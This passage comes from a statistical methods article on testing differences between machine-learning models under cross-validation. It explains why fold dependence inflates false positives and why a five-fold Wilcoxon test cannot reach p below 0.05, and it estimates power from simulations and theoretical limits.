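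The correction matters more when researchers repeat cross-validation. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 50 fold differences from ten-fold cross-validation, the number five repeats would produce. The mean difference is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.040. The naive test divides the mean by 0.040/√50, or 0.0057, which gives $t$ = 4.42 and p = 0.000055. With ten folds, $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$ is 1/9, so the corrected standard error is 0.0145 and $t$ is 1.73. The corrected p-value is 0.091, which is not significant at the 0.05 level.

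Most of the apparent evidence came from the repeats. If a single run of ten folds had produced the same mean and standard deviation, the naive test would have given p ≈ 0.08 and the corrected test p ≈ 0.21. Four more runs on the same patients reduced the naive p-value by a factor of more than a thousand.

### Why repetition cannot replace participants

Repeating cross-validation increases $J$, so $1/J$ shrinks towards zero. The other term in the corrected variance, $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$, stays the same however many times the researchers divide the cohort. Eve and colleagues likewise describe the variance of a cross-validated score as having one part that vanishes as the number of splits grows and another, the covariance between splits, that remains because the dataset is finite.

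The size of the remaining part follows from the earlier formula for two models on the same patients. With 20% of participants discordant and a true difference of five points, one participant's result has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.20-0.0025}$, or 44 points. Call this $s$. The average over a test fold then has a variance of $s^2/n_{\text{test}}$. Multiplying by $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$ gives the limit

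$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar D)\to\frac{s}{\sqrt{n_{\text{train}}}}$$

For 64 training participants, this is 5.6 points. Under the correction, unlimited repeats of cross-validation on 80 people are therefore about as precise as one test of two finished models on 64 new patients.

The next table shows the 95% interval for different numbers of five-fold runs. It uses a standard deviation of 11.1 points between folds, the value expected for folds of 16. The invented results for Models A and B happened to vary less. The false-positive rates assume that the fold differences follow a bell curve and that the correlation is 0.2.

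| Five-fold runs | Fold differences | Naive interval | Naive false-positive rate | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | ±13.8 points | 14% | ±20.7 points |
| 2 | 10 | ±7.9 points | 26% | ±14.9 points |
| 10 | 50 | ±3.2 points | 59% | ±11.6 points |
| 100 | 500 | ±1.0 point | 86% | ±11.0 points |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 100% | ±10.9 points |

A single run leaves a margin of error of about 21 points around a five-point difference, partly because five values give only four degrees of freedom. Ten runs bring the margin below 12 points, and further runs barely narrow it. Some of this gain may be illusory. Just over half of the narrowing comes from the multiplier of the standard error, which falls from 2.78 to 1.96 because the formula assigns 499 degrees of freedom to the 500 differences from 100 runs. Those differences come from only 80 people, so researchers probably know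 the variance less well than this multiplier implies.

Adding participants improves the estimate much more than repeating cross-validation does. With 320 people, one five-fold run would give a corrected interval of about ±10 points, slightly narrower than unlimited runs would give with 80 people. Unlimited runs with 320 people would narrow it to about ±5.4 points.

A narrow spread between repeats can easily make an accuracy estimate look more precise than it is. In another constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, 20 repeats of five-fold cross-validation on 120 people gave an average accuracy of 88.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points between repeats. If the repeats were independent, the 95% interval would be about ±0.6 points. The binomial formula for 120 people gives ±5.7 points, even without accounting for variation in training.

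Repeated splits are still useful, and the corrected formula may understate how much they help. Under Nadeau and Bengio's assumption, with a fifth of the data in each test set, no number of splits could give more precision than a single test set five times as large. Eve and colleagues measured gains well above this, so they recommend splitting repeatedly. On real data, 20 random splits gave as much precision as a single test set up to about 11 times as large. In simulations, 200 splits matched a test set 5 to 15 times as large, depending on the algorithm. However, their measure compares the cross-validated score with the true average quality of the models actually trained, so it leaves out the variation from training.

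Researchers who repeat cross-validation can also misuse the correction. If a team runs five-fold cross-validation 100 times, the correct input to the test is all 500 fold differences. Zeng and colleagues found that applying the correction to each run's average difference instead produces a high false-positive rate. These averages correlate more strongly with each other than the individual fold differences do, because every run uses the whole cohort, and the correction does not account for this extra correlation.

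### Published studies mostly ignore the dependence

Statisticians have known about the problem for more than two decades, but few biomedical studies account for it. Zeng and colleagues found 1,875 model comparisons, of which 867 clearly reported a significance test or a confidence interval. Most of these 867 did not use results from individual folds or did not explain their method well enough to judge, and others reported only confidence intervals. Of the remaining 210 studies, 204 (97%) used tests that assume independent folds, most often the paired t-test or the Wilcoxon test. Only six allowed for the dependence, four of them with the corrected resampled t-test.

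All 210 studies appeared in journals with an impact factor of at least 15. The share that ignored fold dependence did not change detectably between 2020 and 2025, and it showed no association with the impact factor, the strictness of the journal's policies, or whether a study shared its data or code. Among fields with at least ten studies, neuroscience had the lowest share, at 84%. Zeng and colleagues attribute the mistake to a lack of knowledge rather than carelessness, and acknowledge making it in their own earlier papers. Sharing code does not help much if neither the authors nor the reviewers know that the test is wrong for the data.

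The 97% applies only to studies that described their methods clearly enough to check. The many studies with vague descriptions could have done better or worse, though Zeng and colleagues doubt that those studies avoided the problem.

### False positives in simulations

Zeng and colleagues ran the label-scrambling experiment under 420 conditions to find out how much harm the naive test does. The four datasets were images of handwritten digits, brain scans from the UK Biobank, maps of forest cover, and networks of metabolic reactions. They varied the sample size from 100 to 2,000, the share of scrambled labels from 10% to 100%, and the method of tuning. For each condition they drew up to 100 samples with no cases in common, so the trials were independent.

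With one run of ten-fold cross-validation, the naive t-test declared two equally good models different in about 19% of trials, rather than the intended 5%. With 30 repeats, the rate was 77%. The variance formula predicts similar rates of about 15% after one run and 74% after 30 if the correlation is 0.1, the value Nadeau and Bengio would assume for ten folds.

With still more repeats, the rate approached 100%. Two equally good procedures almost never score exactly the same on a finite sample, and adding repeats makes the estimate of this chance gap more precise. If a test treats every fold difference as an independent observation, the gap will eventually become statistically significant.

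Using each person's result instead of the fold averages raised the false-positive rate after one run from 24% to 38% on the metabolic data. The predictions in a fold all come from the same trained model, so their errors are probably even more closely related than results from different folds. DeLong's test, a common method for comparing two AUCs, also treats individual predictions as independent. On the forest data, its false-positive rate was 21% after one run and 77% after 30, compared with 13% and 72% for the naive t-test on fold averages.

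The corrected resampled t-test did much better but was not fully reliable. Zeng and colleagues counted a condition as a failure if the false-positive rate exceeded 5% by more than chance could explain. By this standard, the corrected test failed in 19% of conditions with five folds and 44% with ten. They describe the excess as mild. When they simulated equal models in a different way, the corrected test kept to the 5% level. In the main simulations, its 95% intervals for five folds contained the true difference 95% of the time on average, but the figure varied widely between conditions. Such variation is to be expected from a test that assumes the same correlation for every dataset.

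Applying these results to the invented cohort also requires some extrapolation. The smallest samples had 100 cases, and most were several times larger. Zeng and colleagues report similar conclusions at all the sizes they tested, so results with 80 participants are unlikely to be very different, but the simulations do not show how the corrected test performs with 40 or 50. The two models in each trial also came from the same algorithm. A logistic regression and a neural network may respond differently to shared training data, which could raise or lower the correlation.

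### An invalid test does not make a finding false

Zeng and colleagues recommend reassessing earlier findings rather than dismissing them, and they warn against concluding that 97% of the studies reported false results. Fold dependence affects the estimate of uncertainty but does not bias the estimated difference. If there was no leakage and Model A scored five points higher, five points is still a fair estimate for the population the cohort came from. A large difference may remain significant after correction, and a model comparison may be only a small part of a study's argument.

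Readers can often make a first reassessment themselves. If a paper reports the naive $t$, the number of folds and the number of repeats, then

$$t_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{t_{\text{naive}}}{\sqrt{1+J\,n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}}}$$

For a single five-fold run, the correction divides the naive $t$ by 1.5, so the naive p-value must be below about 0.014 for the corrected p-value to be below 0.05. For a single ten-fold run, the naive p-value must be below about 0.009. With 30 repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, the divisor is 5.9, so the naive $t$ must exceed about 11.5 to remain significant at the 0.05 level.

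## Why a rank test on five folds cannot reach p below 0.05

Researchers who doubt that their fold differences are normally distributed often replace the t-test with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which does not assume normality because it uses only the signs of the differences and the ranks of their sizes. With five outer folds, however, its two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.0625, so a study that uses it at the 0.05 level can never reject the null hypothesis.

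### The 32 sign patterns

The test first drops any fold difference of zero. It ranks the rest by absolute size, from 1 for the smallest to 5 for the largest if none were dropped. For each model, it then adds up the ranks of the folds that model won, and the smaller of the two sums is the test statistic, $W$. If one model wins every fold, $W$ is 0.

If the two models are equally good and the folds are independent, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the five differences have $2^5 = 32$ equally likely patterns of signs. The p-value is the share of these patterns with a $W$ no larger than the observed one. This table covers all 32 patterns, and the leading model is the one with the larger rank sum.

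| Ranks of the folds that the leading model lost | $W$ | Patterns, both directions | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2/32 = 0.0625 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4/32 = 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6/32 = 0.1875 |
| 3; or 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 10/32 = 0.3125 |
| 4; or 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 14/32 = 0.4375 |
| 5; or 1 and 4; or 2 and 3 | 5 | 6 | 20/32 = 0.625 |
| 1 and 5; or 2 and 4; or 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 6 | 26/32 = 0.8125 |
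| 2 and 5; or 3 and 4; or 1, 2 and 4 | 7 | 6 | 32/32 = 1 |

With five folds, a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test can produce only eight p-values. The lowest occurs when one model beats the other on every fold. Under the null hypothesis, all 32 patterns of wins and losses are equally likely, and two of them are this extreme because either model could win every fold. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625.

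A tied fold raises the lowest possible p-value further. Models A and B scored the same in fold 2, which leaves four differences and 16 sign patterns, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.125. The observed p-value is 0.375. Ties are common when accuracy is measured on folds of only 16 participants. With a true difference of five points, about 21% of folds would be tied, and roughly 70% of studies would have at least one tied fold.

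A sign-flipping permutation test has the same limit. It keeps the sizes of the differences, tries all 32 combinations of signs, and counts how many give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed one. The observed combination and its opposite always count, so the p-value is at least 2/32. For $K$ folds without ties, the smallest p-value either test can reach is $2/2^K$.

| Outer folds | Sign patterns | Smallest attainable two-sided p-value | Chance of winning every fold, at 75% per fold |
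|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 | 24% |
| 6 | 64 | 0.0313 | 18% |
| 7 | 128 | 0.0156 | 13% |
| 8 | 256 | 0.0078 | 10% |
| 9 | 512 | 0.0039 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0020 | 6% |

Some software can wrongly return a p-value below 0.05 because it approximates the distribution of $W$ with a bell curve. This approximation works well for large samples, and *Enhanced multi-horizon photovoltaic power forecasting* reserves it for more than 20 pairs. When one model wins on all five folds, the approximation gives p = 0.043. A two-sided Wilcoxon p-value of 0.043 from five folds therefore suggests that the software used the approximation instead of counting the possible sign patterns.

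### HSV-Net against SAM-Med3D

Cheng and Wan's (2026) lung-imaging study, *HSV-Net*, shows how much the choice of test can matter. They compared methods for outlining nodules on CT scans using the Dice score, which measures the overlap between a computed outline and a reference outline and is 100% for a perfect match. The main cohort had only ten patients, so each outer fold trained on eight and tested on two. Their own method, HSV-Net, beat the runner-up, SAM-Med3D, in all five folds, by 1.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.4 and 1.5 points.

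The mean difference is 1.6 points and the standard deviation is 0.35. Four tests on these five numbers give very different results:

| Test | p-value | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 0.0625 | Independent folds, symmetric differences |
| Sign-flipping permutation | 0.0625 | Independent folds, symmetric differences |
| Naive paired t-test | 0.0005 | Independent folds, bell curve |
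| Corrected resampled t-test | 0.0025 | Correlation of 0.2 between folds, bell curve |

The limit of 0.0625 therefore comes from the test, not the data. HSV-Net led another competitor, a version of nnU-Net, by an average of 2.9 points, and the Wilcoxon p-value for that comparison is also 0.0625. It would be the same if every difference were ten times as large.

A t-test can give a lower p-value because it compares the mean difference with the spread of the five values. It assumes that the values come from a normal distribution, and five values are far too few to check this. The corrected version also assumes a correlation between folds, but the assumed value hardly matters in this case. If the values are normally distributed, the p-value stays below 0.05 unless the correlation exceeds about 0.7.

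Cheng and Wan explained that five folds could not produce a Wilcoxon p-value below 0.0625. They did not use a t-test to get around this limit, and they made no claim of p < 0.05. Instead, they reported that HSV-Net ranked first in all five folds on both Dice and a boundary-accuracy score. They also published every fold's Dice score, which makes the other tests in the table possible.

If the folds were independent, one of two equally good models would beat the other on all five folds in 6% of studies. With a correlation of 0.2 between the fold differences, this happens in about 15% of studies, because factors shared by the folds shift all the differences in the same direction. The Wilcoxon and sign-flipping tests do not account for this correlation, so even a p-value of 0.0625 is too low. In simulations by Zeng and colleagues, the sign-flipping test also produced too many false positives.

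Cheng and Wan tuned some of HSV-Net's settings on two patients who later served as test patients in other folds, which may have helped it slightly. SAM-Med3D may also have had an advantage, because it received boxes drawn from the reference outlines, even at test time. Stronger support for HSV-Net comes from a separate dataset of 186 patients, where the researchers trained all the methods afresh and HSV-Net led SAM-Med3D by 1.3 points.

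The study also reports a Friedman test, which ranks all the methods within each fold and tests whether they could all be equally good. Seven methods can be ranked in 5,040 different orders in each fold, so five folds are enough for a very low p-value. Cheng and Wan give a statistic of 28.6 and no p-value. Their published scores put all seven methods in the same order in every fold, which should give the maximum of 30, but p is far below 0.001 either way. This result shows only that the seven methods are not all equally good. Researchers who then use exact two-sided Wilcoxon tests to find which pairs differ still cannot reach p below 0.05 with five folds. *Attention-enhanced YOLOv8n-CLS for lightweight and efficient tomato leaf disease classification* followed a Friedman test with these pairwise tests on five folds.

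### When no pair could have been significant

In *A modular deep learning architecture for interpretable disease prediction*, Rathod, Amrutkar and colleagues (2026) compared six deep-learning models and four simpler ones on data about heart disease, diabetes and Parkinson's disease. They planned Wilcoxon tests on five outer folds and set the significance level at 0.05, which no result could have met. The 16 p-values they list, for heart disease and diabetes, run from 0.1875 to 1, and all appear in the table of sign patterns above.

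Rathod and colleagues point out that the p-value cannot fall below 0.0625 and call the lack of significant results expected. But they also write that this lack of significance confirms that the differences between models are within the range of variation between folds. It cannot confirm this, because the test would fail to reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level however far apart the models were.

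None of the listed p-values is as low as 0.0625, so no model won all five folds in any of these comparisons. The value of 0.1875, for a neural network against logistic regression on the diabetes data, means that one of the two won every fold except the one with the second-smallest difference. This is weak evidence that the models differ, and it does not show that they are equally good.

A rank test can also give a high p-value when the difference in means is large. On the diabetes data, a transformer (a type of neural network) had an average AUC of 0.706, and combining it with a second network raised this to 0.815. The Wilcoxon p-value for this 11-point difference was 0.8125. The transformer's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.165 between folds, so it probably failed badly in one or two of them. Such a failure lowers the mean sharply but counts in the test only as the largest of five ranks.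 A doctor considering the model would want to know about such a failure even when the p-value is high.

Rathod and colleagues recommend choosing between models of similar accuracy on practical grounds, such as cost, ease of interpretation and the reliability of the predicted probabilities. This advice is sensible and does not depend on the tests.

### The smallest attainable p-value and power

Researchers can calculate the smallest attainable p-value before recruiting anyone, because it depends only on the test and the number of observations. Power also depends on the size of the true difference. If the smallest attainable p-value is above the significance level, power is zero however large the true difference is. If it is below, a significant result is possible but may still be unlikely.

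With six folds, the smallest attainable p-value is 0.031 and the next is 0.0625, so the result is significant only if one model wins every fold. Suppose the better model has a 75% chance of winning each fold, independently of the others. It wins all six with probability $0.75^6$, or about 18%, so the study misses the difference about 82% of the time.

A 75% chance of winning each fold is a generous assumption. In the invented cohort, with folds of 16, a model that is truly ten points better wins about 74% of folds, and one that is five points better wins only 56%. Because the folds are dependent, one model wins every fold more often than these calculations suggest, but this also happens when the models are equally good. With six folds and a correlation of one sixth, the value the corrected t-test would assume, the Wilcoxon test would give a significant difference between two equally good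 models in about 9% of studies, compared with 3% for independent folds.

With seven folds, a model can lose one fold and still reach p below 0.05 if the difference between the models on that fold is the smallest or second smallest. With ten, the ranks of the lost folds can add up to as much as eight. When a study makes many comparisons, however, correction lowers the threshold for each, and it may be out of reach even with more folds.

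### Common ways around the limit

A one-sided test counts only the patterns that favour one chosen model, so if that model wins all five folds, p is 1/32, or 0.031. This is legitimate if the researchers choose the model before seeing any results and would treat five wins by the other model as no finding. If they choose after seeing which model won, five wins by either model count as a success, and the true false-positive rate rises to 6%, or about 15% with a correlation of 0.2 between folds. With that correlation, the rate is about 8% even if they choose the model in advance.

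In *Mamba-based state-space modeling with window attention for explainable multi-class gastrointestinal disease diagnosis*, the new model won all five folds. The paper reports the one-sided p-value of 0.031 as significant, but it also gives the two-sided value of 0.0625 and warns that the training sets overlap. *TL-CRANN*, a paper on detecting attacks on networked devices, justifies a one-sided test by saying that the hypothesis of interest is that the new model is better. Almost anyone who proposes a new model could say that, but the test should be two-sided if it would also matter that the new model was worse.

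A one-sided p-value at its lowest possible value carries very little information. In *Explainable AI for phishing URL detection*, Khan, Akter and colleagues (2026) compared their model with 12 others and got p = 0.0313 every time. On a separate test set, the closest competitor was 0.04 points less accurate than their model and the weakest was 21.5 points less accurate. They explain that the shared p-value means only that their model never lost a fold.

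Chowdhury and Al Imtihan (2026), in *CyberShield analytics*, ran the Wilcoxon test and the naive t-test on five folds of network traffic data. The Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.0625 against each of three competing models, and the naive t-test gave 0.002, 0.034 and less than 0.0001. They made the t-test their main test because the Wilcoxon test could not reach significance. They were right about that limit, but the naive t-test rejects the null hypothesis too easily. Dividing its $t$ by 1.5, the correction for a single five-fold run, raises the p-value of 0.034 to about 0.10, while the other two remain below 0.01. Chowdhury and Al Imtihan recommend the corrected test for future studies, and a team that names it in the analysis plan does not have to choose between tests after seeing their p-values.

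In the comparison with p = 0.034, the Wilcoxon test counted one of the five folds as a win even though the two models' scores in it are identical to four decimal places. An exact tie in that fold would have raised the smallest attainable p-value to 0.125.

Dividing the 80 participants into ten folds of eight lowers the smallest attainable p-value to 0.002, but it makes each fold's accuracy much noisier because one participant now accounts for 12.5 percentage points. A model that is truly ten points better would win about 58% of these folds, tie 29% and lose 13%. The test discards ties, so about three of the ten folds would drop out, and the smallest attainable p-value with the remaining seven is 0.016.

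The rank test is also poorly suited to cross-validation folds. *LCMS-Net*, a study of forensic cause-of-death screening with mass spectrometry data, describes the Wilcoxon test as a comparison of two classifiers over several datasets, but applies it to ten folds of one dataset. Unlike separate datasets, which contain different people, any two training sets in ten-fold cross-validation share most of their people. Zeng and colleagues recommend the test for more than five separate datasets, but warn that its power is low with fewer than ten. They found that it gave false positives about as often as the naive t-test when used on the folds of a single dataset.

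Training each model with five random seeds turns five folds into 25 scores. Entering them all in the test as separate observations lowers the smallest attainable two-sided p-value to 0.00000006 but adds no patients. If a model does well on the patients in one fold, it will probably do well on them with every seed, so a lucky result in that fold counts five times.

*CLSP-REQA*, a paper on predicting epileptic seizures, first tested 25 AUC scores, from several seeds in each of five folds, against a fixed AUC of 0.69. Because the seeds within a fold shared the same test patients, the researchers then averaged the scores in each fold and repeated the test on the five means. All five were above 0.69, the lowest at 0.715, and a one-sided test gave p = 0.031. Averaging was the right step, but the paper is wrong to call the five means "genuinely independent", because their training sets still overlap.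 The result is also below 0.05 only because the test was one-sided; the two-sided p-value for the same means is 0.0625.

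## How often tests detect a real difference

A test that can return a p-value below 0.05 may still miss most real differences. To measure how many it misses, researchers need to know which model is truly better, which they cannot learn from a single study of 80 patients. Eve and colleagues therefore drew many small studies from one very large public dataset and used most of the remaining data to establish the true ranking.

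### Three networks with a known ranking

Eve and colleagues compared three neural networks, DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 and WideResNet101, on PatchCamelyon, a dataset of small square images from scans of lymph nodes. The task is to decide whether the centre of each image shows cancer that has spread. All three networks had been pretrained on ordinary photographs. They reserved 244,912 images for measuring true accuracy and drew study sets of 30, 100, 300, 500 or 800 images from another 50,000. For each size they ran 50 studies, each with its own images, splits and random starting state.

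Every study used 20 random splits. Each split used 60% of the images for training, 20% to choose the best stage of training, and 20% for testing. The researchers applied the corrected resampled t-test to the differences between two networks' test scores, using anywhere from the first two splits to all 20.

Comparing three networks in pairs at five sizes gives 15 comparisons. In 14 of them, the reserved images showed a statistically significant difference in true accuracy. The exception was MobileNet against DenseNet with 800 images, where the gap was only 0.06 points. For the other 14, the table shows how often a study ranked the two networks correctly and how often the test gave a significant result in the right direction.

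| Images in study | Better network | Worse network | True gap, points | Right order, 1 split | Right order, 20 splits | Power, 5 splits | Power, 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | DenseNet | MobileNet | 2.6 | 38% | 56% | 2% | 0% |
| 30 | DenseNet | WideResNet | 4.4 | 44% | 74% | 4% | 0% |
| 30 | MobileNet | WideResNet | 1.8 | 50% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | DenseNet | MobileNet | 0.8 | 56% | 60% | 2% | 0% |
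| 100 | DenseNet | WideResNet | 6.7 | 70% | 100% | 4% | 6% |
| 100 | MobileNet | WideResNet | 5.9 | 64% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| 300 | MobileNet | DenseNet | 0.9 | 46% | 82% | 2% | 0% |
| 300 | DenseNet | WideResNet | 2.5 | 62% | 96% | 2% | 0% |
| 300 | MobileNet | WideResNet | 3.4 | 72% | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| 500 | MobileNet | DenseNet | 0.3 | 46% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | DenseNet | WideResNet | 3.6 | 72% | 100% | 8% | 10% |
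| 500 | MobileNet | WideResNet | 3.9 | 78% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 800 | DenseNet | WideResNet | 4.0 | 76% | 100% | 16% | 32% |
| 800 | MobileNet | WideResNet | 4.0 | 74% | 100% | 28% | 26% |

With 20 splits, the test never detected the difference in nine of the 14 comparisons. In 11 of the 14, power stayed at or below 10% for every number of splits from two to 20. Power reached about 30% only in the two comparisons with WideResNet on 800 images.

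The case with 100 images is closest in size to the invented cohort. DenseNet was truly 6.7 points better than WideResNet, and with 20 splits it scored higher in all 50 studies, but the test was significant in only three of them. With 30 images, a true gap of 4.4 points and 20 splits, the better model scored higher in 74% of studies, and the test was significant in none.

Power estimates based on 50 studies are rough. An estimate of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, and no rejections in 50 studies is compatible with a true power of up to about 7%. This uncertainty explains why power sometimes seems to fall as splits are added. For DenseNet against WideResNet on 800 images, estimated power was 28% with eight splits, 24% with ten and 32% with 20.

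### Why a correct ranking is easier than a significant result

A study ranks two models correctly if the better one scores higher by any amount. For a significant result, the lead must also be at least about twice its standard error. In the invented cohort, if Model A is truly five points better and the trained models are fixed, it scores higher in about 81% of studies, ties in 6% and trails in 13%, but the test's power is only about 17%. Even if the true difference were large enough for the better model to score higher in 95% of studies, the power would be only 38%.

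The corrected test requires an even larger lead because part of its variance does not shrink as splits are added. With five splits, the mean difference must be at least 1.9 times the standard deviation between splits to be significant. With 20 splits, the multiple is 1.15, compared with 0.47 for the naive t-test. The corrected test's multiple never falls below 0.98.

In a study of 100 images, each test set has 20. If two networks disagree on 20% of images, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 10 points across splits. The mean difference over 20 splits must therefore reach about 11 points for the test to detect a difference, far more than the true gap of 6.7 points. With 800 images, the threshold and the true gap are both about 4 points, though variation between the trained networks raises the threshold somewhat.

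The correction may also be too strong for these networks. It assumes a correlation of 0.2 between splits, which would be about right if networks from different splits made the same mistakes on the same images. Eve and colleagues estimated redundancy, the part of the correlation that comes from images tested in more than one split, at only about 0.03 to 0.10 for accuracy on PatchCamelyon. If the correlation between the split differences were 0.1, the right standard error with 20 splits would be about a quarter smaller than the corrected one. But redundancy describes a single network's score rather than the difference between two, and it leaves out variation from training. A team with one small dataset could not safely use it to replace the 0.2.

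Eve and colleagues also checked the false-positive rate by comparing each network with itself on different splits of the same study. The test rejected in at most 8% of studies with two splits and at most 6% with three to ten, and the average was below 3%. This check is easy to pass because subtracting a network's scores from its own scores on other splits cancels whatever all the splits have in common. The differences are therefore uncorrelated, and a test that assumes a correlation of 0.2 will be conservative. The simulations by Zeng and colleagues, in which the corrected test sometimes rejected slightly too often, are a better guide to comparisons between different models.

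The high rates of correct ranking depend on the true gap between the models, which researchers do not know. When the gap was below one point, 20 splits ranked the models correctly in only 60% to 82% of studies. Researchers therefore still need a significance test to limit how often they mistake a chance lead for a real difference.

A single split can rank the less accurate model first most of the time. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict star ratings from customer reviews. With 3,000 training reviews, BERT was 0.6 points more accurate on average, but a single split put it ahead in only 24% of studies. XLM-RoBERTa usually did slightly better but occasionally failed to learn the task, which lowered its average. Adding test data to the single split did not help, because each model was still trained only once. Using twenty splits captured more of these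 failures and put BERT ahead in 56% of studies.

### How far the experiment applies to patients

The experiment used image patches, many of them from the same scan, whereas a clinical cohort has one diagnosis per person and often a different mix of variables. All three networks were of the same general type, and the researchers did not tune them beyond choosing the best stage of training. A logistic regression and a neural network could differ more in performance or disagree on more cases, and either would change the power.

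The true ranking also depended on the amount of data. DenseNet was better than MobileNet in studies of 30 and 100 images, but MobileNet was better with 300 and 500. A study of 80 patients can therefore correctly find that one procedure is better at that size, even though the other would be better for a hospital with 500 patients.

Random splits are also less efficient than the folds most clinical studies use. Five-fold cross-validation tests every participant exactly once, but after five random splits with a 20% test share, about a third of the images have never been in a test set, while others have been in several. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) proved in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* that this unevenness adds variance to the estimated performance, and that K-fold cross-validation avoids it, apart from smaller effects that depend on several participants jointly. With 20 splits, the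 effect on the results is probably small, since Eve and colleagues found that repeated K-fold cross-validation improved precision by a similar amount.

O'Connell and Speiser also show that the main part of the variance does not depend on the number of folds. Dividing 80 participants into ten folds instead of five should therefore do little to make the average accuracy more precise. More folds can make the AUC less precise, because the usual method compares only cases and controls in the same fold. Five folds use 320 of the cohort's 1,600 case-control pairs, and ten folds use 160. Leaving out pairs adds noise that depends on how participants happen to be assigned to folds. Cross-validation that evaluates every pair removes this noise.

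### What a test can promise without assumptions

The corrected test relies on an assumed correlation, but Luo and Barber (2024) proved in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* that any test without such an assumption has very low power when the dataset is not much larger than the training set.

Their result covers what they call black-box tests. Such a test may run the two learning procedures as often as it likes, on the real data, on parts of it or on simulated data, and may examine every resulting model. It may not use theoretical knowledge of how the procedures work. Every test based on cross-validation fits this description. Luo and Barber also require a false-positive rate of at most $\alpha$ for every possible pair of procedures and every possible population. If the data can take infinitely many values, as with any continuous measurement, the power to show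 that one procedure is more accurate is then at most

$$\alpha\left(1+\frac{\Delta+c}{\Delta_{\max}-c}\right)^{N/n}, \qquad c=\frac{\alpha^{-1}-1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of participants, $n$ the number used for training, $\Delta$ the true difference in accuracy and $\Delta_{\max}$ the largest difference possible between any two classifiers, here taken as 1.

The hypothetical cohort has 80 participants, of whom 64 are used for training, so $N/n$ is 1.25. At a significance level of 0.05, the power to detect a five-point difference is at most 7.5%, and for a ten-point difference it is at most 7.9%. Even if one procedure were always right and the other always wrong, power could not exceed 17%. For procedures trained on 64 people, a study would need about 3,250 participants before its power to detect a five-point difference could reach 80%.

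These limits are so low because 80 people provide only one independent example of training on 64 people and testing on someone else. Further splits reuse the same people, so they cannot rule out that a procedure works well on this cohort but would fail on most others. Luo and Barber describe a test that divides the data into separate groups of $n+1$ people, trains on $n$ of them and tests on the last. With $n = 64$, a cohort of 80 would produce one prediction. In large datasets, this test comes close to the best possible power for judging whether a single algorithm's error is below a threshold.

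The 7.5% limit on power does not apply to the corrected t-test, because that test is not guaranteed to be valid for every possible pair of procedures. Any power it has above 7.5% depends on its assumptions about the correlation and the distribution of the fold differences. The limit also does not apply to two finished models, which researchers can compare on new patients without knowing how the models would have turned out on other training data.

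Stability is a natural assumption to add. It means that removing one person from the training data hardly changes the predictions. Luo and Barber found that this assumption raises the limit on power only if the procedures are extremely stable. With 64 training participants, the limit stays exactly the same if researchers assume that leaving one out changes whether a procedure is right for no more than about 3% of new patients. Under a much stronger assumption, each procedure would produce nearly equally accurate models from every training sample, so comparing two procedures would be almost the same as comparing two finished models.

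The average error of the models trained in the different folds is easier to estimate, and cross-validation can give valid confidence intervals for it in large samples. In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) showed that comparing two procedures this way requires the difference between their errors to be stable relative to its own variance, even when each procedure is stable. They studied the lasso, a form of linear regression that shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero. Two lasso models with slightly different amounts of shrinkage are each stable, but the difference between their errors is so small that changing one training case has a relatively large effect on it. The intervals for one model were accurate, but those for the difference contained the true value far too rarely, and collecting more data does not solve the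 problem. Clinical researchers should therefore be especially careful when they compare two versions of a model that differ only in a setting.

### Estimating power before the study

Published guidance on sample size is still more useful for evaluating one model than for comparing several. For example, *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) covers the evaluation of models that classify patients using a threshold. A cohort large enough to evaluate one model can be too small for a comparison. A sample of 320 participants is enough to estimate one model's accuracy to within about five percentage points, but detecting a five-point difference between models takes about twice as many.

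*Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (2024) includes a worked example of comparing two finished classifiers on the same patients. In it, 438 patients are needed to detect the difference between an automatic fracture detector with 95% accuracy and a radiologist with 90%. That number fits the case where their errors are unrelated, and about 155 would be enough if the errors overlapped as much as possible. Such calculations don't account for training or the dependence between cross-validation folds.

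A team can include both by simulating the study. It starts with the smallest difference that would matter to patients, say five points, and a plausible discordant share. In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, the pilot's 95% interval for this share runs from about 20% to 56%, so it makes sense to simulate a low, a middle and a high value.

The team then needs a population to draw simulated cohorts from. A large public dataset of similar patients is best because it preserves the relationships between variables. If none exists, the team can generate artificial patients from published averages and correlations. The team trains both procedures on many samples of 64 patients and tests them on thousands of other simulated patients to find the true difference and the discordant share. If either differs from its intended value, the team adjusts the strength of the signal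 in the simulated data and checks again.

The simulation draws perhaps 1,000 cohorts of 80 from this population and runs the whole planned analysis on each one, including the tuning in the inner folds and the final test. The share of cohorts with a significant result estimates the power. A second simulation with two equally good procedures estimates the false-positive rate, which is needed to interpret a high power. With 1,000 cohorts, an estimated power of 20% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 5.7 points for 50 cohorts.

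Computing time is the main obstacle. Each procedure needs 405 fits per cohort, so running two procedures on 1,000 cohorts requires 810,000 fits. Logistic regression, at a hundredth of a second per fit, would take a little over two hours. A neural network that needed a minute per fit would take about a year and a half on one machine.

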